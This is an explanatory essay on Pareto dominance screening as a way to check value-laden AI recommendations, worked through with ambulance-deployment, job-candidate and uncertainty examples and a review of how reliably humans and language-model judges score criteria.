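# Checking Whether an AI Recommendation Is Beaten on Every Criterion: Pareto Dominance Screening

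## Recommendations, criteria and the dominance relation

Pareto dominance screening is a method for checking a recommendation when the choice involves several values. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, looks for an available alternative that does at least as well as the recommended option in every relevant respect and better in at least one. If the reviewer finds one, the recommendation fails. The method is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and planners and engineers used this comparison long before people took advice from language models. It lets a reviewer reject some AI recommendations without saying how much one value is worth relative to another.

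### Why such recommendations are hard to review

A value-laden recommendation is advice to choose one option where the choice depends on how competing values are balanced, not on facts alone. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of deciding how far a donor liver may travel to reach a patient. Wider sharing reaches the sickest patients wherever they live, but it also increases transport time, the risk of damage to the organ, and costs. Researchers can simulate the deaths and distances that would follow from each rule, but simulations can't determine how many extra deaths a fairer spread across regions would justify. An AI system's recommendation of one rule therefore implies a judgment about that tradeoff, even if the answer doesn't mention it.

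A reviewer who wants to know whether the recommended rule is the best one also has to take a position. That can require the same moral deliberation that the recommendation called for, which leaves the reviewer with their own answer and little use for the machine's. Reviewing more quickly doesn't solve this problem. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to studies that had online raters compare a chatbot's ethical advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. He points out that a rater who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought.

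Reading the model's stated reasons does not help much either. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) warns that good moral reasoning can be hard to distinguish from rhetoric that merely justifies a verdict. In the experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), moral advice from ChatGPT swayed participants' judgments whether or not it came with a supporting argument. Most reviewers cannot rely on expertise, either. Cholbi (2018) observes in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that two physicists can verify each other's claims about physics, while a layperson has to trust them. Liberal societies are reluctant to give anyone that kind of authority over moral questions.

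These problems are worse in the usual setting, where a system is in use and the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this arrangement to "consultancy" in research on AI debate, in which a single model argues for an answer and a less knowledgeable judge questions it. When experimenters assigned the model the wrong answer half the time, judges did worse than when two sides argued against each other. With human consultants, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

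### Checking and producing

Much research on AI oversight is based on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike's 2022 defence of OpenAI's research plan, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls this a very general principle and finds it in mathematics, sport, consumer products and hiring. One of his examples is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A paper takes upwards of 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours in total to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual explanation that a producer has to search a vast space of possibilities, while a checker only has to examine one candidate. *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some direct evidence from hard mathematics. Three models graded their own solutions step by step, and all three judged steps correctly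 more often than they had written correct ones.

Mathematics is a favourable case, though. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy ones, where the standard is hard to specify and reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper focuses on those where human judgement is systematically flawed. It is about safety research, not moral advice, but "is this the best way to balance cost against fairness?" seems to be a fuzzy task, and nobody has shown that people judge it reliably.

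Dominance screening replaces that question with a narrower one, which has a clear answer once people agree on a list of criteria and a table of scores. The check is then a few comparisons between numbers, although adding a criterion can change the result. The criteria and scores are the specification for the check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes the general point that verification is easy only after somebody has written the specification, and that writing it is itself production work.

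### The ambulance example

An ambulance service asks an AI system how to deploy its vehicles, and the system recommends plan A. The service could also choose one of three other plans. The table gives each plan's median response time across the whole area, its response time in the district that waits longest, and its yearly cost.

| Plan | Median response (min) | Worst-district response (min) | Yearly cost |
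|---|---|---|---|
| A (recommended) | 8.0 | 14 | $2.0m |
| B | 7.5 | 13 | $1.9m |
| C | 6.5 | 19 | $2.1m |
| D | 9.0 | 11 | $2.2m |

The *option set* is all the alternatives the service could choose. For now, assume it contains only these four plans. A *criterion* is one respect in which to compare options, with an agreement on which direction is better. There are three criteria here, and lower is better on each. A *score* is how well one option does on one criterion, so plan A's score on worst-district response is 14 minutes.

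The table contains no *weights*, the numbers that express how much a gain on one criterion is worth in losses on another. If the service valued a minute off the worst-district time at $300,000 a year and a minute off the median at $100,000, plan D would beat plan B. Its two-minute advantage in the worst district would be worth $600,000, which is more than the combined value of its 1.5-minute disadvantage on the median ($150,000) and its extra spending ($300,000). If a minute in the worst district were worth only $150,000, plan B would win. Many automated systems use weights like these. In Wang's account, the planning software in a self-driving car adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use and picks the trajectory with the best total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and no one claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement about who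 should bear the risk.

### Three strengths of dominance

Dominance compares two options criterion by criterion, without adding up their scores. It has three forms, which differ in strength. Here sᵢ(x) is the score of option x on criterion i, and lower scores are better, as in the ambulance table.

| Relation | Condition for x over y |
|---|---|
| Weak dominance | sᵢ(x) ≤ sᵢ(y) on every criterion |
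| Pareto dominance | sᵢ(x) ≤ sᵢ(y) on every criterion, and sᵢ(x) < sᵢ(y) on at least one |
| Strict dominance | sᵢ(x) < sᵢ(y) on every criterion |

Screening uses Pareto dominance, and "dominates" without a qualifier means that from here on. (Game theorists use "weak dominance" for a relation that already includes one strict gain, so the word needs care across fields.)

Small changes to plan B show why the middle strength is the useful one. In the table, B is better than A on all three criteria, so it dominates A in every sense. If B cost $2.0m, the same as A, the tie would rule out strict dominance. B would still be faster everywhere for the same money, so a test requiring strict gains on every criterion would wrongly pass a recommendation of A. If B instead matched A on every score, each plan would weakly dominate the other, and a reviewer who rejected plans on weak dominance would have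 to reject both. Toffano and Wilson (2022), in *Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors*, call two such alternatives equivalent and note that a list can keep one and drop the other, because one is acceptable exactly when the other is.

Toffano and Wilson work with a more general relation, in which one alternative must do at least as well as another under every possible model of the user's preferences and strictly better under at least one. Treating each criterion as one such model gives Pareto dominance. They point out that the relation is transitive (if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z) and has no cycles. So if we start from a dominated option in a finite set and repeatedly move to one that dominates the current option, we never revisit an option and must eventually reach one that nothing dominates. By transitivity, this last option also dominates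 the first. Screening therefore never eliminates every option, and each option it eliminates is dominated by one that remains.

An option is *non-dominated*, or *Pareto-optimal*, if no option in the option set dominates it. The *Pareto frontier* is all the non-dominated options together.

### Working through the pairs

Four plans make six pairs.

| Pair | Where the first is better | Where the second is better | Result |
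|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | nowhere | median by 0.5 min, worst district by 1 min, cost by $0.1m | B dominates A |
| A and C | worst district by 5 min, cost by $0.1m | median by 1.5 min | neither dominates |
| A and D | median by 1 min, cost by $0.2m | worst district by 3 min | neither dominates |
| B and C | worst district by 6 min, cost by $0.2m | median by 1 min | neither dominates |
| B and D | median by 1.5 min, cost by $0.3m | worst district by 2 min | neither dominates |
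| C and D | median by 2.5 min, cost by $0.1m | worst district by 8 min | neither dominates |

B dominates A in the first pair, and neither option dominates the other in the remaining pairs, so the frontier consists of B, C and D. We can confirm more quickly that these three are undominated. An option that is alone in first place on some criterion can't be dominated, because no rival does at least as well on that criterion. B is the cheapest plan, C has the lowest median and D has the lowest worst-district time.

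Only B dominates A. A reviewer who could compare A only with C or D would have no grounds for rejecting it, because each of them is better than A in some respects but worse in others. Rejecting A does not mean choosing B, since a service that cares most about its most remote district may have good reason to pick D. But it has no reason to pick A while B is available, as long as the three criteria are the right ones and the scores are accurate.

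Dominance checks are familiar in public administration. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for British civil servants by the Government Analysis Function, puts the check right after the table of scores, before anyone asks stakeholders what they prefer. The liver allocation study that Wang describes followed a similar order on a larger scale. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, recorded total deaths, regional variation in access, transport distance and the severity of the cases that received transplants, and plotted which policies were dominated. They left the choice among policies on the frontier to the policy community.

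### Maximal and optimal options

Two terms from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen describe the ambulance service's situation. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, complains that writers on ethics often overlook the difference. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal. If there are only two options and neither is at least as good as the other, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

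Sen gives the example of a terrorist group that threatens to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, with no loss of life, and also to kill a thousand people somewhere else. A man called Ashraf can prevent one of these but not both. Even after reasoning as far as he can, he may not be able to conclude that either rescue is at least as good as the other. He can still be sure that both are better than many other outcomes, such as the destruction of all Iraq. Both rescues are then maximal but neither is optimal, and Sen claims that Ashraf can sensibly choose either one. If he insisted on finding a best option first, he would be like Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story that starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better.

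If dominance is the only ranking, B, C and D are all maximal and none is optimal. To be optimal, B would have to match or beat C on the median and D in the worst district, and it does neither. The maximal and optimal options are the same only when the ranking is transitive and complete, meaning that it leaves no pair unranked. Weighting the criteria is one way to make it complete.

Sen also separates two reasons why a ranking might have gaps. Incompleteness is *assertive* when the gap is itself the conclusion, as it is for Ashraf. It is *tentative* when more information or thought might close the gap, but the decision has to be made now. Sen's earlier article, *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), already notes in its abstract that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging.

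The gaps between B, C and D could be of either kind, or could disappear after a moment's reflection, because dominance uses so little of what people know about their own values. Wang gives the example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in one respect, so neither dominates, yet nobody finds the choice hard. The absence of dominance therefore shows only that this test doesn't rank the options. A reviewer may still find B plainly better than D, exactly as good, or impossible to rank against it.

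A reviewer can check whether a particular alternative beats a recommendation, or whether any alternative does. Three comparisons of numbers were enough to show that B beats A. With only four plans on the list, checking whether any of them beats a recommendation takes hardly more work. But a real ambulance service could move any station or change any crew's hours, so it has far more options than the plans someone has written down. Showing that none of them beats B would take far more work than showing that B beats A.

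## Why a dominated recommendation can be rejected without setting weights

Three comparisons show that plan B dominates plan A. To conclude that the ambulance service should reject A, a reviewer also needs four premises:

1. The listed criteria cover everything that matters to the choice.
2. Doing better on one criterion, with the others held fixed, never makes an option worse overall.
3. The scores are right.
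4. The service could actually choose B.

If all four hold, the service should reject A whatever weights it puts on the criteria. People can dispute the list of criteria, and scores can contain errors, but we assume for now that the list and the scores are correct.

### The proof

Let V(m, w, c) be someone's overall valuation of a plan with median response time m, worst-district response time w and yearly cost c. Assume that V rises whenever one of these numbers falls and the other two stay the same. V doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Now change plan A into plan B one score at a time:

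V(8.0, 14, 2.0) < V(7.5, 14, 2.0) < V(7.5, 13, 2.0) < V(7.5, 13, 1.9)

The first plan in this chain is A and the last is B, so B is better. The two in the middle are hypothetical, and they don't have to be feasible as long as the person can say how good they would be. The same argument works for any number of criteria. Criteria on which the options tie add no steps, but Pareto dominance guarantees that there is at least one step.

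Premise 2 is slightly weaker than the assumption in this proof because it allows an improvement to make no difference. With Premise 2, each "<" becomes "≤", so B is at least as good as A. The two can tie only if the person does not value any of B's gains, and such a person still has no reason to insist on A.

If a minute off the median is worth *a* dollars a year and a minute off the worst-district time is worth *b*, B's weighted-sum advantage over A is 0.5*a* + *b* + 100,000. That comes to $450,000 with the earlier weights of $100,000 and $300,000, and $601,000 with weights of $1,000,000 for the median and $1,000 for the worst district. No choice of weights can make the total negative, because every term is a gain. B's advantage over D is 1.5*a* − 2*b* + 300,000, which includes a loss, so its sign depends on the weights. It is −$150,000 with the first weights and $1,798,000 with the second.

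### When criteria interact

Many decision tools assume a weighted sum. Bhattacharjya and Kephart, in *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps*, note that this form applies only when the criteria are mutually preferentially independent, which means roughly that a person's tradeoffs between some criteria don't depend on the levels of the others. The proof above doesn't require this independence. A minute off the worst-district time may be worth a great deal when the median is slow and very little when it is fast, but B still beats A as long as saving that minute is never a loss.

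Premise 2 fails when the interaction turns a gain into a loss. Suppose the table listed response times for a northern and a southern district instead. Plan E gives 10 minutes in the north and 14 in the south, while plan F gives 7 and 14 at the same cost, so F dominates E. A councillor who also cares about the gap between the districts might count one point against a plan for each minute of response time and two for each minute of difference. E then has 24 + 8 = 32 points against it and F has 21 + 14 = 35, so the councillor prefers E.

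Many people would object that keeping the north slow doesn't help the south. The dominance check can't settle this dispute about equality. A reviewer who accepts the councillor's concern can list the gap between north and south as a separate criterion, and then neither plan dominates the other.

For some quantities, neither higher nor lower is always better. Crews busy 20% of the time waste money, and crews busy 95% of the time can't respond to a surge in calls. Bhattacharjya and Kephart note that an analyst can sometimes redefine such a criterion, for example as the distance from a target level.

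### Whether the alternative is available

Toffano and Wilson assume that the user is free to choose any alternative in the set. A reviewer of a real recommendation has to check that the better-scoring alternative is available. Plan B might require longer shifts than labour law permits, or depend on a new station that the service can't afford to build. The landlord of a building that B would use may have let it to someone else since the analyst drew up the table. In any of these cases, B's better scores give the service no reason to reject A.

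Sometimes an objection that an option is unavailable shows instead that one of its scores is wrong. Suppose B needs a new station that costs $3m, and the service could borrow the money. Spread over twenty years, without interest, that adds $150,000 a year. B then costs $2.05m a year, slightly more than A, and no longer dominates it. B is still available, but its listed cost was wrong because it left out the station.

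Availability also depends on who is choosing and when. A shift manager may have no power to close a station that the city council could close next year. A combination of plan C's median time and plan D's worst-district time counts as an available alternative only if someone shows how to run a service that achieves both. An organisation can easily call an alternative "unrealistic" when it would rather not try it, so a defender of A should be able to name the law, budget limit or expired offer that rules B out.

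### Rejecting A without choosing B

B dominates A, which is enough to reject A, but B isn't necessarily the best plan. D ranks first with the first set of weights above, and C ranks first with the second.

B could also turn out to be dominated. If someone proposed plan G, with a median of 7.4 minutes, a worst-district time of 12 minutes and a cost of $1.9m, G would dominate B and therefore A. Because dominance is transitive and has no cycles, a finite option set always contains a non-dominated plan that dominates A. The service can therefore replace A with that plan without doing worse on any criterion.

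An infinite set may contain no such plan. If the service could, with everything else unchanged, cut its costs to any figure above $1.5m but not to $1.5m itself, every plan would be dominated by a slightly cheaper one.

A rejected option can also distort the choice among the remaining ones. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, model the *attraction effect*, in which adding an option that only one existing option dominates makes people more likely to choose the dominating option. Plan A is such an option, since B dominates it and C and D don't. In one of their two models, people pay more attention to some criteria than to others and credit an option for its rank on each.

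In a simplified version of the ambulance service example, suppose a manager gives 60% of the weight to the worst district and 20% to each of the other two criteria. If she compares only B and D, awarding two points for first place on each criterion and one for second, D leads by 1.6 to 1.4. If she adds A and awards three, two and one points, B leads by 2.4 to 2.2. Nothing about B or D has changed, so it makes sense to remove A before choosing between them.

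### Uncertain outcomes

So far each score has been a single number, but scores can depend on things nobody knows yet, such as how severe next winter will be or whether a plan will get the planning permission it needs. A *state of the world* is one complete way these questions could turn out. Under uncertainty, "x dominates y" can mean at least three things, which the table defines for one criterion, the number of deaths.

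| Relation | Condition for x over y |
|---|---|
| Dominance in every state | x leads to no more deaths than y in any state, and to fewer in at least one state with a positive probability |
| Stochastic dominance | for every number n, x's chance of more than n deaths is no higher than y's, and for some n it is lower |
| Dominance in average scores | x's expected number of deaths is lower |

Dominance in every state implies stochastic dominance, which implies a lower average. Neither implication works in reverse.

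Dominance in every state is as strong as dominance under certainty, because y never does better than the option that dominates it, however things turn out. The reviewer can therefore reject y without knowing the probabilities of the states or the decider's attitude to risk.

Stochastic dominance requires probabilities. Suppose a flood is equally likely to hit the east or the west of a city. Under plan X, no one dies if the flood hits the east and 10 people die if it hits the west. Under plan Y, 9 people die if it hits the east and no one dies if it hits the west. X does better in an eastern flood, so Y isn't at least as good in every state. But Y stochastically dominates X, because it gives an even chance of 0 or 9 deaths, while X gives an even chance of 0 or 10. Y therefore has the higher expected value for anyone who cares only about the number of deaths and always prefers fewer. Someone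 with a special duty to people in the east could still prefer X.

Dominance in average scores is much weaker than stochastic dominance. For example, one option might cause 6 deaths for certain, while a gamble has an even chance of causing 10 deaths or none. The gamble averages 5 deaths, so it looks better in a table of averages. But neither option stochastically dominates the other, because the gamble has a 50% chance of causing more than 6 deaths and a 50% chance of causing none, while the certain option has no chance of either.

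A risk-averse decider might measure harm by the square of the number of deaths. Six certain deaths then score 36, while an even chance of no deaths or ten scores an average of 50, so this decider refuses the gamble. A decider who counts every death equally accepts it. Both think fewer deaths are better, and they differ only over risk. A reviewer who enters the expected deaths, 6 and 5, in the table and rejects the certain option has assumed, like the second decider, that an even chance of saving six more people outweighs an even chance of losing four more.

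Averages are easier to defend when the same choice comes up many times and the results are independent. Across a hundred such choices, the certain option leads to 600 deaths, while the gambles lead to about 500 and have only about a 2% chance of leading to more than 600. This defense doesn't apply to a hard winter, which affects every district at once.

Comparing chances one criterion at a time can also mislead. Suppose plan P always leaves exactly one of two districts without an ambulance in a storm, with equal chances for each. Plan Q leaves both without one 49% of the time and covers both the rest of the time. Each district's risk is 50% under P and 49% under Q, so Q is better for both. A council that most fears leaving both districts without an ambulance may still reasonably choose P. Checking dominance in every state avoids this problem because it compares complete outcomes.

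### Agreement based on contradictory predictions

Sometimes the criteria are the preferences of the people affected, with one column for each party. Dominance then becomes the Pareto principle of welfare economics. If nobody prefers A to B and somebody prefers B to A, society should prefer B. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that this principle is too broad because people can agree on an option for incompatible reasons.

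Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer, fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for it if the people of the poor country agree. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the traditional way of life disappears, and welcomes this. The other group loves the traditional way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but at least one is wrong about what it will do. Mongin calls shared preferences with conflicting reasons *spurious unanimity*. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the starker case of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

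Mongin argues that an outside observer needs a reason to rank the bridge above no bridge, and that a preference alone isn't a reason. The observer has to look at people's reasons for their preferences, and here those reasons conflict. So their agreement doesn't oblige the observer to favour or oppose the bridge. This doesn't assume that anyone is irrational. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, there are infinitely many such cases whenever two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

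Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, explain the problem in terms of trade. Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, while Bill thinks the chance is one third. If they bet their dollars on it, each expects to end up with $1.33, so both prefer to bet. The same equations describe two people who swap an apple for a banana because one prefers apples and the other bananas. But tastes can't be mistaken, while Ann and Bill can't both be right about the oil price. If they agreed on any one probability, Bill would expect to lose whatever Ann expected to gain.

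Several repairs limit the cases in which agreement counts:

- Mongin considers counting unanimous preferences only when people agree on both the probability rankings and the value rankings behind them.
- Gilboa and colleagues require that everyone affected prefers the new option, and that some single set of probabilities exists under which they would all still prefer it. Nobody has to hold those probabilities.
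- Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, whose proposal Gilboa and colleagues discuss, add that the shared probabilities must be a weighted average of the ones people actually hold.
- Gayer, whom they also cite, would require everyone to gain under each person's probabilities.

The oil bet fails all of these tests. The rule proposed by Gilboa and colleagues still allows useful trades between people who disagree. In their example, Agnes, a computer scientist, gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is 30% and agrees to put up $1m for half of a $10m profit. He expects to gain at any probability above one in six, and so does Agnes, who bears none of the loss, so the deal would attract them both even if they agreed on such a probability. Gilboa and colleagues allow the shared probabilities to fall outside the range of those people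 hold because, if each person might be wrong, they might all be wrong in the same direction. In the later *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the rule may be too narrow for people who don't think in precise probabilities.

Mongin eventually rejects his own repair too, because people can agree on the probabilities and still mislead an observer. For example, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, see only their own ball, and put it back. Both then report that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. A person would say this only after drawing a white ball, since the other ball is probably black. An observer who hears both reports can therefore work out that both balls were white, which makes the total even. The problem disappears once the two people hear each other's reports and revise their own.

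These arguments weaken a dominance check whenever its columns rest on different predictions, even if the columns are response times and costs. Suppose the operations team assumed that calls will fall when it calculated B's response times, while the finance team assumed that they will rise and bring in more revenue when it calculated B's cost. B might then beat A on both criteria in the table without beating it on both in any single future. Following Gilboa and colleagues, a reviewer can ask for one forecast under which B dominates A. If the teams used a common forecast, the objection doesn't arise, though that forecast may still be wrong.

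People also keep their right to decide when their unanimity is spurious. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that a unanimous decision is legitimate because citizens made it. The people in his example may be entitled to their bridge even though their agreement doesn't show that it is better.

### Near-dominance and even swaps

Suppose B cost $2.01m a year instead of $1.9m. It would still be faster on both measures, but A would be $10,000 cheaper, so B wouldn't dominate A. Most reviewers would still reject A, but they would have to judge that taking half a minute off the median and a minute off the worst-district time is together worth more than $10,000 a year. That judgement is easy, but it is about weights. For example, someone who valued the two kinds of minute equally would keep A only if each minute was worth less than about $6,700 a year.

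Decision analysts call this *practical dominance*. It is used in even swaps, a method that John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published in 1998, which adjusts the options until one dominates. Bhattacharjya and Kephart illustrate it with a manager, Zoe, who is choosing among four job candidates. Experience is in years and the other scores run from 1 to 5, with higher being better.

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Diane |
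|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Technical skills | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Communication | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| References | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Chris dominates Diane, so Zoe drops her. Alice is well ahead of Bob on everything except communication, where he leads by one point, so Zoe drops him for practical dominance. Alice and Chris tie on communication, so Zoe sets that criterion aside. Chris is still ahead on technical skills. Zoe decides she would give up one year of Alice's experience to raise Alice's technical score from 3 to 4, so she replaces Alice with an equally good imaginary candidate who has 5 years of experience and a technical score of 4. This candidate dominates Chris, so Zoe hires Alice.

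Zoe never wrote down a full set of weights, but she weighed criteria against each other twice. When she dropped Bob, she judged that his lead in communication was worth less than Alice's leads elsewhere. When she made the swap, she treated one point of technical skill as equal to one year of experience. That figure didn't have to be exact, because Alice would still have dominated Chris if Zoe had given up as many as four years for the point. At four years, the two would have tied on experience, and Alice would still have had better references. A reviewer can report a limit like this without defending a precise weight.

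Limits also help with pairs that dominance leaves unranked. If everyone at the ambulance service agreed that a minute in the worst district was worth no more than $150,000 a year, B would be at least as good as D, however much they valued the median. Software can apply the same reasoning. *A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier* (Mustajoki and Hämäläinen, 2005) uses partial information about someone's preferences to find practically dominated options. Bhattacharjya and Kephart's program instead estimates how likely the user is to prefer one option to another, and suggests rejecting the less preferred one when the probability is high enough.

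A little information about weights can settle many comparisons. Bhattacharjya and Kephart consider an option that scores 0.2 and 0.6 on two criteria, each running from 0 to 1 with higher better. If rivals are spread evenly over all possible scores, the option dominates 12% of them and 32% dominate it, which leaves 56% unranked. If the overall value is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1 and the first between 0.4 and 0.6, the unranked share falls to about 16%.

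There is less encouraging evidence on whether people make such swaps reliably. Mustajoki and colleagues (2005), in *Observations from computer-supported Even Swaps experiments using the Smart-Swaps software*, tried the method with 20 engineering students. In preliminary results, the software's suggestions seemed to help considerably, especially on large problems, but this finding was based on the students' opinions of the process. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, showed experimentally that the order of the swaps can affect the outcome. The seminar slides *System debiasing* suggest two causes: loss aversion and a tendency to give extra weight to whichever criterion is used to measure the swaps. Strict dominance checks avoid this problem because nobody has to judge how much of one criterion is worth giving up for another,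 and the order of the checks doesn't affect the result.

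## How reliable the scores have to be

Pairwise screening takes little work only if the scores already exist or are easy to get. Rejecting plan A took only three comparisons because the table already held the scores, but producing scores can take far more work than comparing them. Zhao and Eckman (2026), in *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability*, compared 1,001 designs for a queueing network on two criteria. A desktop computer took about 8 milliseconds to work out which designs to drop, while producing the scores took 50 simulation runs for each design, or about 50,000 in all.

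### Measured and judged criteria

Suppose an AI system recommends a care home for an elderly man, and his daughter compares it with a second home on monthly fee, travel time and respect for his autonomy. She can look up the fee and the travel time, but not a score for autonomy. One home lets residents lock their doors and refuse visitors, while the other lets them eat when they like and go out without asking.

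To say which home respects autonomy more, she has to weigh some freedoms against others, which is the kind of judgement the dominance check was meant to avoid. She only needs to rank the homes, not score them out of ten, but even the ranking may be hard to justify. She could replace "autonomy" with a separate criterion for each freedom. Each criterion would be easier to check, but each home would then be better on at least one of them, so neither would dominate.

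The closest evidence on how much harder it is to score criteria that require judgment comes from research on AI assistants for scientists. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three model judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples. Agreement was 78–84% on the fairly objective criterion of whether the work addressed its requirements, but only 50–66% on the more subjective criterion of clear execution.

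### How errors build up

Suppose a reviewer compares two options on each criterion, and each comparison has an independent 0.9 probability of being correct. The probability that all the comparisons are correct is then 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for three criteria and 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 for six. To have a 90% chance of getting all six right, the reviewer would need about 98% accuracy on each.

When errors are independent, a reviewer is more likely to miss real dominance than to find false dominance. If B beats A on all six criteria and the reviewer has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, a single error makes A look better on that criterion, so the reviewer misses the dominance 47% of the time. If B is worse on one criterion, the reviewer finds false dominance only by getting that criterion wrong and the other five right, which happens about 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁵).

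Even a 6% false-positive rate can produce many errors when there are many alternatives. Suppose two alternatives dominate the recommendation and twenty others fall short on exactly one criterion. On average, the reviewer will correctly identify 1.06 alternatives as dominating and wrongly identify 1.18. Since more than half of those identified would be errors, a reviewer should rescore any alternative that seems to dominate before rejecting the recommendation.

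Errors are often not independent. A reviewer who likes an option overall tends to score it well on every criterion. Thorndike documented this pattern, called the halo effect, in human ratings in 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites it as a reason to have model judges consider one criterion at a time.

In an extreme case, the reviewer might get every comparison right in 90% of reviews, while in the other 10% a general liking for one option tips every comparison in its favor. Accuracy on each criterion is still at least 90%. The table shows how often the reviewer reaches the wrong verdict with six criteria.

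| True position | Mistake | Independent errors | Shared liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| B dominates A | missing it | 47% | 10%, if the liking is for A |
| B is worse on one criterion | finding that B dominates | 6% | 10%, if the liking is for B |
| B is worse on three criteria | finding that B dominates | 0.07% | 10%, if the liking is for B |

When errors are shared across criteria, the reviewer misses fewer real cases of dominance but has much less protection against false ones. If errors are independent, an alternative with three real disadvantages almost never passes as dominating. But a reviewer who likes the alternative overall can miss three disadvantages as easily as one, because all six favourable scores come from a single impression.

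### Model judges that score by criterion

Reviewers can also have a language model do the scoring. They usually give it a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and ask for a verdict or score on each. Most studies of this method test it on written answers, not plans or policies, so their figures are only a rough guide to how well it would work in a dominance check.

Two capable models often disagree about whether an output meets a criterion. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged the output of three research systems against 931 criteria and gave the same verdict in 78.5% of 2,793 cases. At that rate, they would agree on every criterion in a set of six only 23% of the time, if their disagreements were independent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65 for the weakest system but 0.40 for the strongest. Scores may therefore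 be least reliable for good options, which a reviewer most wants to compare.

Agreement between models doesn't show that their scores are accurate either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), more clearly worded criteria made model judges agree more with each other but not with humans.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 models with human markers on 2,377 student essays, with the hypotheses and analysis registered in advance. On 977 Portuguese-language essays, each model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56. On four sets of English essays, the best models' scores correlated with one trained marker's at 0.51 to 0.69, while a second trained marker's scores correlated with the first's at 0.62 to 0.77.

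The models differed far more in severity. On the Portuguese essays, which were scored out of 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human markers and the harshest 189 below. A constant difference cancels out if one judge scores both options, but it can create or hide dominance if different judges score them. A model update can have the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, so a reviewer who switched to the newer model halfway through a table would put the later options at a disadvantage.

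Sunkavalli also found a halo effect in the models' scores on the five separate criteria, but no credible evidence that it was stronger than in trained humans. That comparison depended heavily on the method. In a test with six cheaper models, scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect, reducing the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines how a model's verdict on one criterion changes when it judges other criteria at the same time. The model Qwen3-32B was tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with a list of criteria for each. It judged the criteria one at a time and then all together. The two methods gave the same verdict on 88.7% of individual criteria, but they matched on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. If verdicts changed independently at that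 rate, about 30% of ten-criterion lists would stay the same, so the simple multiplication above comes fairly close to the observed 36%.

The assumption that scores change independently fits less well on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. 72% of Qwen3-32B's individual scores matched, which would leave about 9% of lists intact if changes were independent. The actual figure was 25%, which suggests that the changes came in clusters. Random variation doesn't explain the changes, because every model's scores matched at least 98% of the time when the experimenters repeated the scoring with different random seeds. The changes were also larger for longer lists. Qwen3-32B's scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, likewise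 warns that each extra criterion creates more opportunities for interference.

The order in which a prompt lists criteria and possible scores also affects the scores a model gives. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked six models to score stories and summaries on several criteria in one prompt. A criterion's position in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. In a separate experiment, reordering the possible scores changed the top-ranked answer on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset. Averaging over several random orders helped the more biased models, and five orders gave about 85% of the improvement that ten did.

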